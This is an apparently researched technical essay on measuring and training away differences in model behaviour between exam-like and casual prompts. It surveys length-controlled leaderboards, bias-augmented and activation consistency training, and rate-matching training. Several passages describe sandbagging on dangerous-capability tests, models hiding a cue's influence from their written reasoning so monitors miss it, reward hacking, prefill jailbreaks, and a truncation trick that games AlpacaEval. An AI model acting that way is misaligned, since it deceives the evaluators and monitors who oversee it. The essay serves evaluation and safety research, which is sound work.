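The bias mainly lowers the scores of the models the rule is supposed to favour. With 25 samples per framing and λ = 1, model B's expected score drops from 0.70 to about 0.65. Model A's drops only from 0.600 to 0.597, because its real gap is large enough that the measured gap is seldom negative. This halves B's lead and raises the value of λ at which the two models tie from 0.5 to about 0.66. Taking the worst of many framings makes the bias larger. With ten framings and 25 samples each, a model with a true rate of 0.7 in every framing would score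 about 0.56.

With 24 runs per cell and λ = 1, a model with no gap and a success rate near 0.7 would lose about 0.05 on average. With the Urdu exam header, GPT-OSS-20B would lose 0.083 at medium reasoning and nothing at high reasoning, where its accuracy was lower with the header. A penalty this unstable isn't much use for ranking models.

Taking more samples reduces the false penalty, but only in proportion to 1/√n. Getting it below 0.01 takes about 670 samples per framing for a model with a success rate of 0.7.

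Held-out estimation removes most of the bias without more data. The evaluator splits the replies into two halves, uses the first half only to decide whether the gap is positive, and uses the second half to measure its size. If there is no true gap, the second measurement is as likely to be negative as positive, and the average penalty is zero. The evaluator can then swap the halves and average the two results. However, the estimate is noisier, and a model sometimes receives a small bonus when its score should not change. The method also slightly underestimates small real gaps, because the first half sometimes fails to show them.

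Shrinkage multiplies the measured gap by a factor that reflects how much of it is likely to be real:

factor = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of true gaps among comparable models, and s is the standard error of the measured gap. This version assumes that true gaps average zero. If τ is 0.05 and s is 0.13, the factor is about 0.13, and the false penalty for model B falls from 0.05 to less than 0.01. But model A's measured gap of 0.20 would then count as only about 0.03. Because 25 samples provide so little evidence, shrinkage nearly removes the penalty.

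A fourth remedy could be modelled on a method from a different field of measurement. *Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tests models that return probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. It measures calibration error, the average difference between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. This error is positive in any finite sample, even for a perfectly calibrated model. *Typedbench* therefore simulates 200 sets of correct answers for a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences, and reports the real error as a multiple of the simulated one. With 500 questions, the simulated error ranged from 0.002 to 0.049 depending on the question, so the raw figures weren't comparable.

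An evaluator could do the same for framing by shuffling the labels "exam" and "casual" among each question's replies many times and calculating the penalty each time. The average over the shuffles estimates the penalty that chance alone would produce. Subtracting this average from the actual penalty would overcorrect a model like A, whose penalty contains almost no bias, so it is probably better to publish both numbers side by side.

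### Gains that come from real ability

Even if the evaluator has plenty of data and model A's gap of 0.20 is certainly not due to chance, discounting it may be a mistake.

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word), and it can read back what it has already written. When an exam prompt asks for the steps of 347 × 286, writing them out gives the model more computation and a place to store the partial products. If it then gets the right answer more often, the improvement in problem-solving is real. By contrast, exam-like prompts improved the format of GPT-OSS-20B's code repairs but not their content, which is a gain in presentation only.

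Whether to discount the first kind of gain depends on what the score is for. A score meant to predict what casual users will get should leave the gain out, because those users won't see it. The gain should count if the score is meant to show what the model can do. The higher score is the relevant one for a developer who can add a request for steps to every prompt in a product.

An evaluator can separate the two kinds of gain by fixing the reasoning budget, the amount of text the model may write before its answer. Let P* be the score when the casual prompt gets as much reasoning as the exam prompt produced. The gap then splits into two parts:

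R − P = (R − P*) + (P* − P)

The first part is the gap that remains once computation is equal, and the second is the change in the casual-prompt score from extra computation. Suppose model A's score under the casual prompt rises from 0.60 to 0.77 with the longer budget. Then 0.17 of its gap comes from computation and 0.03 from something else. An evaluator who wants the score to keep counting elicited ability can replace P with P* in the first rule, which at λ = 1 gives model A 0.77 instead of 0.60.

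Using the same reasoning setting doesn't keep the budget constant, because the length of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning still varied with the prompt at a fixed setting. A shared upper limit also fails if the casual replies stop well short of it. The evaluator has to make the model continue until the lengths match, or forbid reasoning under both framings. Both methods are artificial, and text written only to fill a quota may not help the model. Models that reason before every reply, as GPT-OSS-20B does, can work through a problem even when the visible answer is a single number, which may be one reason its accuracy changed so little.

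### Underperformance on tests and training on the pairs

Model C does worse on prompts that look like exams, so its score under the one-sided penalty is 0.60 for every value of λ. That score does not reflect the 0.80 that C reaches on ordinary-looking prompts.

This would be a serious failure if C were sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Evaluators also test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, where a low score is reassuring. If a model solves 10% of such tasks when the prompt looks like a test and 50% when it looks like a user's request, both the penalty and the worst-score rule give a score of 10%. For dangerous abilities, the evaluator should report the highest score over framings, although chance inflates this score for the same reason that it deflates the worst score. Publishing the gap with its sign is safer in any benchmark,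 because a large negative gap is a warning that a one-sided penalty discards. The gap can't show whether the underperformance is deliberate, since a model may also do badly because a long exam header confuses it.

Publishing the matched prompts creates another weakness. Under the first rule with λ at or near 1, a developer gains most by raising the plain score, and the easiest way to do that may be to train on the published casual versions until the answers match those to the exam versions. This benefits users if the improvement carries over to other casual prompts, but a model that has learned only the published phrasings will show no measured gap and still behave as before on other prompts.

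An evaluator can keep some framings private, write new ones after a model's release, and compare the model's gap on the published wordings with its gap on the new ones. A model with no gap on the published pairs and a gap of 0.15 on new ones has probably learned the published pairs.

### Regression on length and style

Leaderboards based on preferences instead of right and wrong answers have used regression since at least 2024. AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark in which a judge model compares the tested model's replies to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model. The judge tended to prefer longer replies, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) uses regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both replies had the same length.

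They fitted a logistic regression with three terms:

probability of a win = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The model term is the difference in general strength between the two models, and the instruction term allows for instructions that suit one of them better. The length term is a fitted coefficient multiplied by tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference). Because tanh levels off, a reply that is already much longer gains little by growing further. The adjusted win rate is calculated from the fitted regression with the length term set to zero.

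They tested the correction by telling models to be as concise or as detailed as possible, which is close to changing the framing. The table gives the percentage win rate under the concise prompt, then under the detailed one.

| Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023 preview) | 22.9 / 64.3 | 41.9 / 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 24.6 | 23.0 / 23.2 |
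| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 / 23.2 | 21.6 / 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 24.4 | 18.2 / 30.3 |

The correction works very well for Mixtral and fairly well for GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the baseline. For the other two models, the gap between the prompts shrinks only a little. Claude 2.1's falls from 15.2 points to 12.1. Dubois and colleagues report that the normalised standard deviation across prompts fell from 25% to 10%, but part of that fall must come from the higher win rates. The remaining gap could be length bias that the regression missed, or detailed replies could be more useful.

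*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found a similar remaining effect. The length-controlled win rate of a Llama 3 8B model trained to follow length instructions varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length requested.

A correction can also create a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut a GPT-4 model's replies down to a few characters, except where a reply was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the many losses to short replies and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. Limiting the size of the length coefficient lowered this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate, and had almost no effect on honest entries.

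The main evidence for the corrected score is that it agrees more closely with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for one. The correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the bootstrap p-value for the improvement was 0.07. This agreement doesn't prove that the length bias has gone, because human voters may share it.

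A few months later, the Arena's own operators found that they did. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how they added style to the Bradley–Terry model behind the ranking. In a Bradley–Terry model each competitor has a strength, and the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two strengths. The extended version is

probability that the left model wins = logistic(β_left − β_right + γ · z)

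where β is a model's strength, z lists the differences in style between the two replies, and γ holds the fitted effect of each difference. The features were length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, they divided the difference by the sum of the two values, so that 40 tokens against 20 counts as a big difference and 520 against 500 as a small one.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. With all four style features in the regression, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

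LMSYS warned that the analysis is observational and that some things, such as working through a reasoning question, may raise both length and quality. The regression cannot separate useful length from padding, so a model that wins because it reasons at greater length can lose credit for it. This limits how much the method can help with exam framing. Controlling for length makes sense when a human voter or a judge model may reward a long reply for its appearance. But a program that checks whether the answer to 347 × 286 is 99,242 does not reward length itself. If longer replies are right more often on such a check, the working may be the reason, and controlling for length would discount real ability.

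The regression also controls only for the features that someone thought to measure. After models on the Arena became more emotionally expressive, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and sentiment to the list in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*.

The leaderboard, now called Arena, still uses the method. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that it added two terms to the Bradley–Terry fit in May 2026. One corrects for a preference for the left-hand model in battles that start inside an ordinary chat. The other corrects for an advantage of models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena also still publishes style-controlled results. *Text style control is out of sync*, by andreferretti, reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash, which joined the leaderboard in May 2026, was missing from the public table, and the maintainers then updated the table.

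A regression can include framing as a term. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave an OLMo-3 model 76 tasks that test for behaviour such as evading shutdown, at 16 stages of its training. They labelled each prompt by whether it was openly harmful, whether it appealed to a social good and whether it presented people as an obstacle. Together these labels explained about 15% of the variation in scores. The average score fell from 0.303 at the first stage to 0.224 at the last, and removing a direction linked to harmful framing left both averages unchanged to three decimals. This check may be weak evidence, because the averages would automatically stay the same if the analysis centred the scores first. The harmful and neutral prompts also contain different tasks, so the regression can't separate framing from content as cleanly as it could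 if the same tasks appeared under each framing.

### Publishing the spread

TypedBench, released by Sharma and colleagues in October 2026, puts each question to a model in several wordings and applies no penalty. It reports the median accuracy over "friendly" wordings (those that state the task fairly), the lowest and highest accuracy, and the flip rate, which is how often the model's top answer changes between wordings.

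The most revealing question asks for the priority of a customer's support ticket. The rule gives zero to two points for the urgency of the issue, adds one if the customer is angry and one for a gold or enterprise account, and caps the total at four. Each model received 500 tickets under the original wording and five paraphrases of the rule. The first model in the table is commercial, the Kev models are open decoders with 9 and 4 billion parameters, and Laya is a smaller open encoder.

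| Model | Median accuracy | Lowest to highest | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13.0 | 0.874 | 0.708 to 0.946 | 0.209 |
| Kev-9B | 0.565 | 0.476 to 0.660 | 0.342 |
| Kev-4B | 0.446 | 0.382 to 0.528 | 0.292 |
| Laya (typed-decisions version) | 0.383 | 0.347 to 0.412 | 0.288 |

Rewording the same rule changed Jev's accuracy by 24 points, about twice the difference between the medians of the two Kev models. Kev-9B's lowest score is below Kev-4B's highest, so an evaluator who tested each with a different wording could rank them in the wrong order. Jev would still rank first whichever of these wordings were used, because its lowest score is above the highest score of the other three.

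A narrow range can be misleading. Laya's accuracy varies by only 6.5 points, so a spread penalty would treat it as the steadiest of the four, but its flip rate shows that its answers change about as often as Kev-4B's. The range is narrow because the changes mostly cancel out. Laya's median accuracy is also barely above the 0.338 that a program would get by always giving the most common priority.

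The median has a practical advantage over the worst score because chance errors don't systematically lower it. It also depends less on which wordings the evaluator includes. Sharma and colleagues report their adversarial wordings separately, with good reason. One misleadingly suggests that 1 is the typical answer. Another leaves out the definitions of the two lower urgency levels, so a worst-score rule that included it would penalise a model for lacking information it was never given.

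TypedBench compares paraphrases rather than exam-like and casual prompts, so its results are not evidence about exam framing, but an evaluator could reuse its reporting layout. One row would give the median, range and flip rate over several exam headers, and the next would give the same statistics over several casual phrasings.

The benchmark's own control experiment shows that a model can get a perfect result without using the question. Sharma and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small text classifier, on thousands of tickets and emails from the same generators, after removing those that matched the test. It scored 1.000 on every question under every wording, and none of its answers changed. Its only input is the ticket or email, so the wording of the question could not affect it. If the company changed its priority rule, the classifier would keep applying the old one.

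## Training a model to repeat its plain-prompt response

Unlike the DistilBERT classifier, a language model takes the question's wording as input, so a developer who wants it to behave the same way under exam-like and casual prompts has to train it to do so. The training objective must also rule out useless kinds of consistency.

### Agreement needs an anchor

A simple form of the regularizer that Ahmed and colleagues propose is

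loss = task loss + λ × D( p_θ(· | exam prompt), p_θ(· | plain prompt) )

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and p_θ(· | x) for the probabilities it gives to all possible responses to a prompt x. D is a divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the positive number λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against the task. A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

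KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [ p(y) / q(y) ]

The sum runs over all responses y, and it is zero only when p and q are identical.

Suppose a model replies with a bare number 90% of the time under the plain prompt and 50% of the time under the exam prompt. If we count only whether the reply is a bare number, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Training can remove it by raising the exam rate to 90%, lowering the plain rate to 50%, or lowering both to zero. A model that gives the same answer to every prompt also has zero divergence. The task loss penalizes this solution, but only on prompts for which the developer has correct answers, and a large λ can outweigh that penalty.

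Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the consistency term in a more general form:

average of d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) )

τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting the input x or of sampling a response, f is whatever the developer wants to match, and d is a measure of distance. The formula covers output probabilities as well as internal activations, but contains nothing about whether the shared behaviour is any good.

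Most methods therefore compare the model in training with a frozen copy of itself, which keeps the original weights θ₀ and sees only a reference prompt. For exam framing, the obvious reference is the plain prompt:

D( p_θ₀(· | plain prompt), p_θ(· | exam prompt) )

The first distribution is now fixed, so in the example the divergence is zero only when the exam rate is 90%. Answering "42" to everything incurs a large penalty.

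The anchor prevents collapse, but the model learns to repeat whatever it already does on the reference prompt, including its mistakes. Africa and Mani tried seven consistency methods on 108 models they had fine-tuned to misbehave. Some of these models were sycophantic, meaning they agreed with users who were wrong. Sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method, and rose in most of the others. Reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes in a scoring rule, usually decreased.

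Consistency training predates chat models and comes from semi-supervised learning, where labelled examples are scarce. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Xie and colleagues (2020), who trained models to make the same prediction for an unlabelled example and an altered copy of it.

### Copying the response

Bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT, puts the anchor into the training data. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced it to stop models from following misleading hints. It has four steps:

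1. Take a clean prompt, with no hint in it, and sample a response from the current model.
2. Add a cue to the prompt, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B.
3. Pair the cued prompt with the response to the clean prompt.
4. Fine-tune the model on many such pairs, mixed with general instructions and the model's own responses to them.

Nobody has yet published a BCT dataset for exam framing as far as these experiments go, but a row for the multiplication from earlier might look like this:

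| Part of the row | Content |
|---|---|
| Clean prompt, used only to obtain the target | whats 347 x 286? just the number pls |
| Training prompt | Question 4 (5 marks). Calculate 347 × 286. An examiner will mark your answer. Write only the number. |
| Target response | 99242 |

Both prompts ask for a bare number. If the training prompt said "Show every step", the same target would teach the model to disobey that instruction. The row also contains no verified answer, so if the frozen model had replied 99142 to the casual prompt, BCT would train the model to repeat that error in exams. For a model that reasons before it answers, the target normally includes the reasoning, so training would also move the length of its reasoning closer to what the casual prompt produced.

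The fine-tuning loss is the usual one:

BCT loss = −Σ log p_θ( y_t | cued prompt, y_<t )

where y_t is the target's token number t and y_<t is everything before it. Averaged over many sampled targets, this equals KL( p_θ₀(· | clean prompt) ‖ p_θ(· | cued prompt) ) plus a constant. BCT is thus the anchored divergence without the task loss, and the general instruction data does some of the work of keeping the model's other abilities intact.

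Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 pairs and 10,000 general instruction examples. In the pairs, the user suggested a randomly chosen answer, which was sometimes correct, so that the model would learn to ignore the suggestion rather than contradict it. As a control, they trained another copy on clean prompts with the model's own responses to them, to measure the effect of further fine-tuning alone.

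The biased reasoning rate is how often the model picks a particular wrong answer when the prompt points to it, minus how often it picks that answer without the cue. When the cue was a suggested answer, the rate fell from 23% to 3% on question sets that weren't in the training data. It fell to 16% in the control, so about a third of the drop came from fine-tuning of any kind.

The model also became less susceptible to eight other biases that it hadn't trained on, with the average rate falling from 43% to 27%, compared with 38% in the control. The rate fell from 36% to 10% when an example in the prompt carried a wrong label, but only from 67% to 59% when the prompt contained an argument for a wrong answer. The average reduction on the other biases was 37% when the training data used 64 paraphrases of the suggestion, written by GPT-4, but only 20% when it used a single phrasing.

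The model lost little ability. Its accuracy on clean prompts fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, and the control did no better. The model's instruction-following score was 8.35 before training and 8.41 after. BCT also reduced biases it wasn't trained on by nearly as much when only 2,000 of the 100,000 training examples were BCT pairs.

In a test particularly relevant to exam framing, they wrote ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions and measured how much the model's answers varied, using entropy, which is zero when all ten answers agree. Entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, the same as in the control. Training the model to ignore suggested answers did not reduce its sensitivity to wording.

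An exam header that changes the length or format of a reply without pointing to a particular answer may be more like a paraphrase than a suggested answer. A developer would then need exam and casual pairs in the training data, and couldn't rely on transfer from sycophancy training. Later experiments on consistency training also mostly use suggested answers or wrappers (text placed around a request). None of them used marking schemes in training, so their relevance to exam framing is inferred from the similar structure of the problem.

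### Copying internal states

A developer can also train a model so that its internal activations, before it writes anything, match those it has on the plain prompt. Irpan and colleagues call their version activation consistency training (ACT). It uses the residual stream, the vector of numbers for each token that every layer reads and updates.

They first checked whether matching these vectors would help at all. While Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, read a prompt with a suggested wrong answer, they overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompt. The model then avoided the suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. Overwriting a single layer gave 65%, so they decided to match all layers in training:

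ACT loss = average over l and t of ‖ h_θ(l, t; cued prompt) − h_θ₀(l, t; clean prompt) ‖²

h(l, t; x) is the residual-stream vector at layer l and token t when the model reads prompt x. The second vector comes from the frozen copy, so training moves only the first. The average covers only the longest run of identical tokens at the end of the two prompts, because training on all positions made the model behave erratically.

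Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added two more targets. Attention consistency training, or AttCT, matches attention weights. Each layer has several attention heads, and for each token, a head spreads a total weight of one over that token and the earlier ones, which determines how much information it takes from each. The loss is

AttCT loss = average over layers, heads and shared tokens of JSD( A_clean ‖ A_cued )

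where A is one such set of weights. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. It stays finite even where one distribution gives zero weight to a token and the other doesn't. Their other method, MLPCT, matches activations inside the feed-forward part of each layer, using the angle between the two vectors.

All these internal methods require access to the model's weights and activations. BCT requires only a way to sample responses and fine-tune, which some companies offer for closed models.

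The methods also differ in what they constrain. BCT constrains the whole response, including the reasoning, but not the activations behind it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that BCT can teach a model to stop mentioning a cue that still influences it. ACT and AttCT constrain how the model processes the prompt, but not the wording of the reply. The model can still attend to the cue while it writes, which may be one reason why overwriting the activations didn't remove sycophancy completely.

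The position of the exam text matters a lot for methods that train on internal activations. If a header about marks comes first and the question after it is identical in both versions, ACT can match activations over the whole question. If a notice about an examiner comes last, the shared ending may be only the few tokens that close the prompt. Training on the tokens before the notice would have no effect, because a token's activations in these models don't depend on later text and so are already the same in both versions.

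Gautam and colleagues encountered this limit with attacks that supply the first words of the model's reply. The prompt comes before those words, so the attack doesn't change the prompt's activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attacks raised compliance by 52 percentage points before training, 50 after ACT, 46 after AttCT and zero after BCT. Rewording the question in the exam version causes a related problem, because the two prompts then share few tokens to match.

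### Where the experiments disagree

Irpan and colleagues compared BCT and ACT on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode off. They trained on the question sets Chua and colleagues used and tested on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested.

| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT |
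|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

The paper's conclusion that ACT and BCT reduce sycophancy equally well fits the results for the Gemma models. The support is weaker for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the 95% interval for ACT (85.9 to 87.4) overlaps with the untrained model's (85.2 to 86.7). ACT also lowered Gemini's accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions from 90.3% to 87.8%, while BCT's decrease to 89.1% is within the margin of error.

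The same experiments show why the model should generate its own training targets. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on responses that GPT-3.5-Turbo had written for the earlier study, Gemini's MMLU accuracy fell to 66.4%. A developer who reused an old set of plain-prompt answers to train a new model would risk a similar drop.

BCT worked much better than ACT against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Averaged over two test sets, attacks on Gemini succeeded 57.5% of the time before training, 38.1% after ACT and 5.7% after BCT. But the model also answered fewer harmless requests that looked suspicious. It answered about 94% of them before training, 88.3% after ACT and 75.5% after BCT. Training with both losses at once gave almost the same results as BCT alone.

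The two losses seem to lead to different solutions. During BCT on Gemma 3 4B, the activations for the clean and cued prompts moved further apart, even as the responses became more alike. ACT hardly reduced the BCT loss.

Gautam and colleagues got a very different result for BCT. They trained five open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on 4,000 sycophancy prompts, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. The frozen copy is the same model with the additions switched off. The first two columns of results give the biased reasoning rate after training as a fraction of the rate before, so lower is better. The last column gives how often the models agreed with users on a separate sycophancy test written by Anthropic.

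| Method | Held-out prompts | MMLU | Agreement on the Anthropic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| BCT | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| ACT | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| MLPCT | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| AttCT | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.84 |

On MMLU, BCT removed only 5% of the bias on average and increased it in Qwen3-8B, while the internal methods removed 90% or more. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that BCT and ACT are about equally effective. Tuning may explain the difference, because Irpan and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each method separately, and a learning rate that suits one loss may be far too low for another. We can't safely rank the methods on sycophancy until someone compares them after tuning each with equal care.

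The last column shows how narrow the learning can be. ACT nearly eliminated the effect of suggested answers in multiple-choice questions, but the models still agreed with users 80% of the time on the Anthropic test. BCT's slightly better average comes mostly from Gemma-3-27B, which went from 0.92 to 0.46, while the other four models improved by five points at most. Training on exam framing could be just as narrow.

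AttCT reduced the average jailbreak success rate on one test set from 35% to 27%, while with BCT it was 36%. But AttCT raised the success rate on Qwen3-4B, which had been the most resistant model, from 6% to 27%. The paper's jailbreak figures for ACT aren't usable, because they appear in one table while a note to another says that ACT was not part of the jailbreak tests.

General training data did no visible harm to BCT in the GPT-3.5 experiments, but it interfered with AttCT. On Gemma-3-4B, AttCT alone reduced the biased reasoning rate on held-out prompts from 0.44 to 0.02. The rate ended at 0.10 when Gautam and colleagues interleaved a little training that kept the model close to its original behaviour on general text, and at 0.28 when they interleaved a lot.

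BCT was clearly better than the three internal methods when the problem built up over a conversation. Gautam and colleagues had a simulated user reject Gemma-3-27B's answers for 20 turns. A judge model then rated 62% of its replies to open-ended requests as highly distressed. BCT reduced this to zero, using calm replies to the original request as targets, while the internal methods raised it to between 85% and 90%. Most of the conversation has no counterpart in the clean prompt, so these methods had little to match. They might have the same difficulty with exam cues spread over a long task, such as repeated notices of review.

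### Training on the model's own attempts

A weakness of BCT is that its fixed targets train the model only to continue text that the frozen copy wrote. In use, the model continues its own text, and the training data never covered cases where that text has started to follow the cue.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model write its own response to the cued prompt at every step. The frozen copy then reads the clean prompt and calculates how probable it finds each token of that response. Training reduces

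average of log p_θ( y_t | cued prompt, y_<t ) − log p_θ₀( y_t | clean prompt, y_<t )

over responses y that the current model has written. This is the KL divergence with its two distributions in the opposite order from BCT. If the model opens its reply to the exam version of 347 × 286 with "Method:", the frozen copy, which has seen only a casual request for the number, will give that word a very low probability. Training then makes the word less likely. The method, OPCT for short, requires no written targets.

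The sycophancy experiments used three models, including GPT-OSS-20B, with 14,222 pairs for training and 6,000 for testing. On average, the models gave the suggested wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after OPCT. Measured by the biased reasoning rate, BCT removed 36–72% of the bias and OPCT removed 76–85%. Han and colleagues also used LoRA and tested on MMLU questions, and one of their models was Qwen3-8B, so neither LoRA nor the choice of questions can by itself explain BCT's weak results in the five-model comparison.

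The results for GPT-OSS-20B matter most here because Ahmed and colleagues used that model to measure the effects of exam-like prompts. BCT on sycophancy lowered its scores by 15 to 35 percentage points on three tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following. After OPCT, its scores stayed within about seven points of the originals. BCT on jailbreaks left it with single-digit accuracy on all three tests. GPT-3.5 had lost only 1.4 points of accuracy in the original BCT experiments, so the damage must depend heavily on the model or the training recipe. Anyone who tries BCT on exam framing with GPT-OSS-20B should therefore check its general abilities before attributing a smaller framing gap to better behaviour.

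Han and colleagues also tested the jailbreak defences with an attacker model they had trained against each defended model. OPCT blocked about 99% of attacks. BCT blocked fewer, but the paper is inconsistent about how many. Its summary gives 87%, while its per-model results average about 95%.

A third experiment reversed the usual arrangement by giving the frozen copy more information than the model in training. The frozen copy's prompt included a safety fact, for example that children under two shouldn't eat uncut cherry tomatoes, while the model in training saw only a parent's request for a recipe. OPCT taught models to raise such hazards unprompted, and it did better than fine-tuning on fixed responses in two of three models and about as well in the third. The reference prompt can therefore be the one with the extra text. If an exam header makes a model more accurate, a developer could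 in principle use the exam prompt as the reference and train the model to answer the casual prompt as it answers the exam prompt.

OPCT takes more compute than BCT because every training step requires new responses from the model and a scoring pass by the frozen copy, whereas BCT generates its targets once. It depends on the frozen copy as much as BCT does. If that copy gets 347 × 286 wrong on the reference prompt, it will give the wrong digits a high probability, and training will reinforce them.

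## Training a model to reach the same outcomes at the same rate

BCT and OPCT both train a model's reasoning as well as its answer, which is a problem when the cue indicates that the model is being tested. The LessWrong post *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* suggests training a model on openly hypothetical scenarios, then using consistency training to make it behave the same way in realistic ones. Elstner, a safety researcher, replied that under BCT the model would still see the hint that it was in a test but would learn to write its reasoning as if it hadn't. Elstner worried that the model might pick up a general habit of "know it internally, don't let it into your reasoning".

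This may matter less for sycophancy. A user's guess that the answer is B is irrelevant to how the model should work out the answer, whereas "An examiner will check your reasoning" can be a true statement about the model's situation. Elstner wasn't sure the distinction is clear-cut, because in both cases the developer has decided that the text shouldn't affect behaviour. Another reason to treat the two differently is that people who monitor models look in the reasoning for signs that a model has recognised a test. The QwQ-32B experiment showed that such remarks are a poor guide to what drives behaviour, but training that removes them leaves monitors with even less evidence.

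Elstner suggested using reinforcement learning that rewards only the final action, so that mentioning the test would not lower the model's reward. Imran and colleagues, including Elstner, later developed such a method, called rate-matching consistency training (RMCT).

### Following a cue without mentioning it

Obfuscation means that a model stops mentioning a cue in its written reasoning while the cue still influences it. To measure it, an evaluator has to know when the cue changed the answer. Imran and colleagues sample one response to each question with the cue and one without. Let b be 1 if the cued response picks the option the cue points to, and 0 otherwise, and let u be the same for the uncued response. Then

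towards-bias switch rate = average of max(0, b − u)

away-from-bias switch rate = average of max(0, u − b)

The biased reasoning rate, which Han and colleagues used to test OPCT, is the share of questions where adding the cue moved the answer to the suggested option, minus the share where it moved the answer away from that option. If half the answers switch towards the cue and half switch away, the rate is zero even though every answer has changed.

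Chance also raises both of the separate rates. If a model picks a certain wrong option 20% of the time whether or not the cue is there, 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of questions will appear to switch towards the cue and another 16% away from it. In the RMCT experiments, the away rate was small compared with the towards rate, so chance probably explains little of the original effect.

Imran and colleagues then calculate how often the model mentions the cue, counting only the questions where its answer switched towards the cue. Without this restriction, mentions could fall simply because a model that no longer follows a cue is less likely to discuss it. Any text that wouldn't make sense without the cue counts as a mention. This test is lenient, and a monitor who didn't know the cue would probably notice fewer mentions.

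Even the restricted measure can fall without any obfuscation. Suppose the model's answers switch towards the cue on 30 of 100 questions, 25 because of the cue and 5 by chance, and the model mentions the cue in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. The mention rate is 21 out of 30, or 70%. If training reduces the first group to 5 questions, the rate falls to 5 out of 10, or 50%, although the rate within each group is unchanged.

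### Rewarding a response for its effect on the rate

RMCT starts with a choice of outcome, such as "the final answer is the option the cue points to". For each training question, the model writes N responses to the cued prompt and N to the clean one. A program sets T to 1 for responses that show the outcome and to 0 for the rest. The rate p for a prompt is its average T, and the clean prompt's rate serves as the reference, p_ref. Each response to the cued prompt then earns

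reward = −(p − p_ref) × (T − p)

Suppose the model picks the suggested option in 40% of its responses to the cued prompt and 5% of its responses to the clean one. The rewards for cued responses are:

- with the outcome: −(0.40 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.40) = −0.21
- without the outcome: −(0.40 − 0.05) × (0 − 0.40) = +0.14

Training makes the first kind of response less likely and the second kind more likely. Both rewards shrink to zero as the cued rate approaches 5%, and change sign if it falls below 5%. The model therefore isn't trained to avoid the suggested option altogether, which would be a mistake because the option may sometimes be right.

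The formula comes from trying to minimise ½(p − p_ref)². With the reference rate held fixed, the gradient of this quantity with respect to the model's weights is (p − p_ref)∇p, and

∇p = average of (T − p) ∇log π(y)

where π(y) is the model's probability of writing response y. Reinforcement learning changes the weights along the average of reward × ∇log π(y), so the reward above moves them in the direction that reduces the squared gap. The true rates are unknown, and using measured ones introduces a bias of order 1/N, which is small at the N of 128 in the experiments. A KL penalty also keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

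This reward doesn't depend directly on the reasoning. By contrast, a BCT target comes from a prompt without the cue, so it can't mention the cue, and fine-tuning on it makes any mention less likely. OPCT also discourages mentioning the cue, because its frozen copy assigns low probability to a phrase like "the user suggests B" even when the final answer ignores the suggestion.

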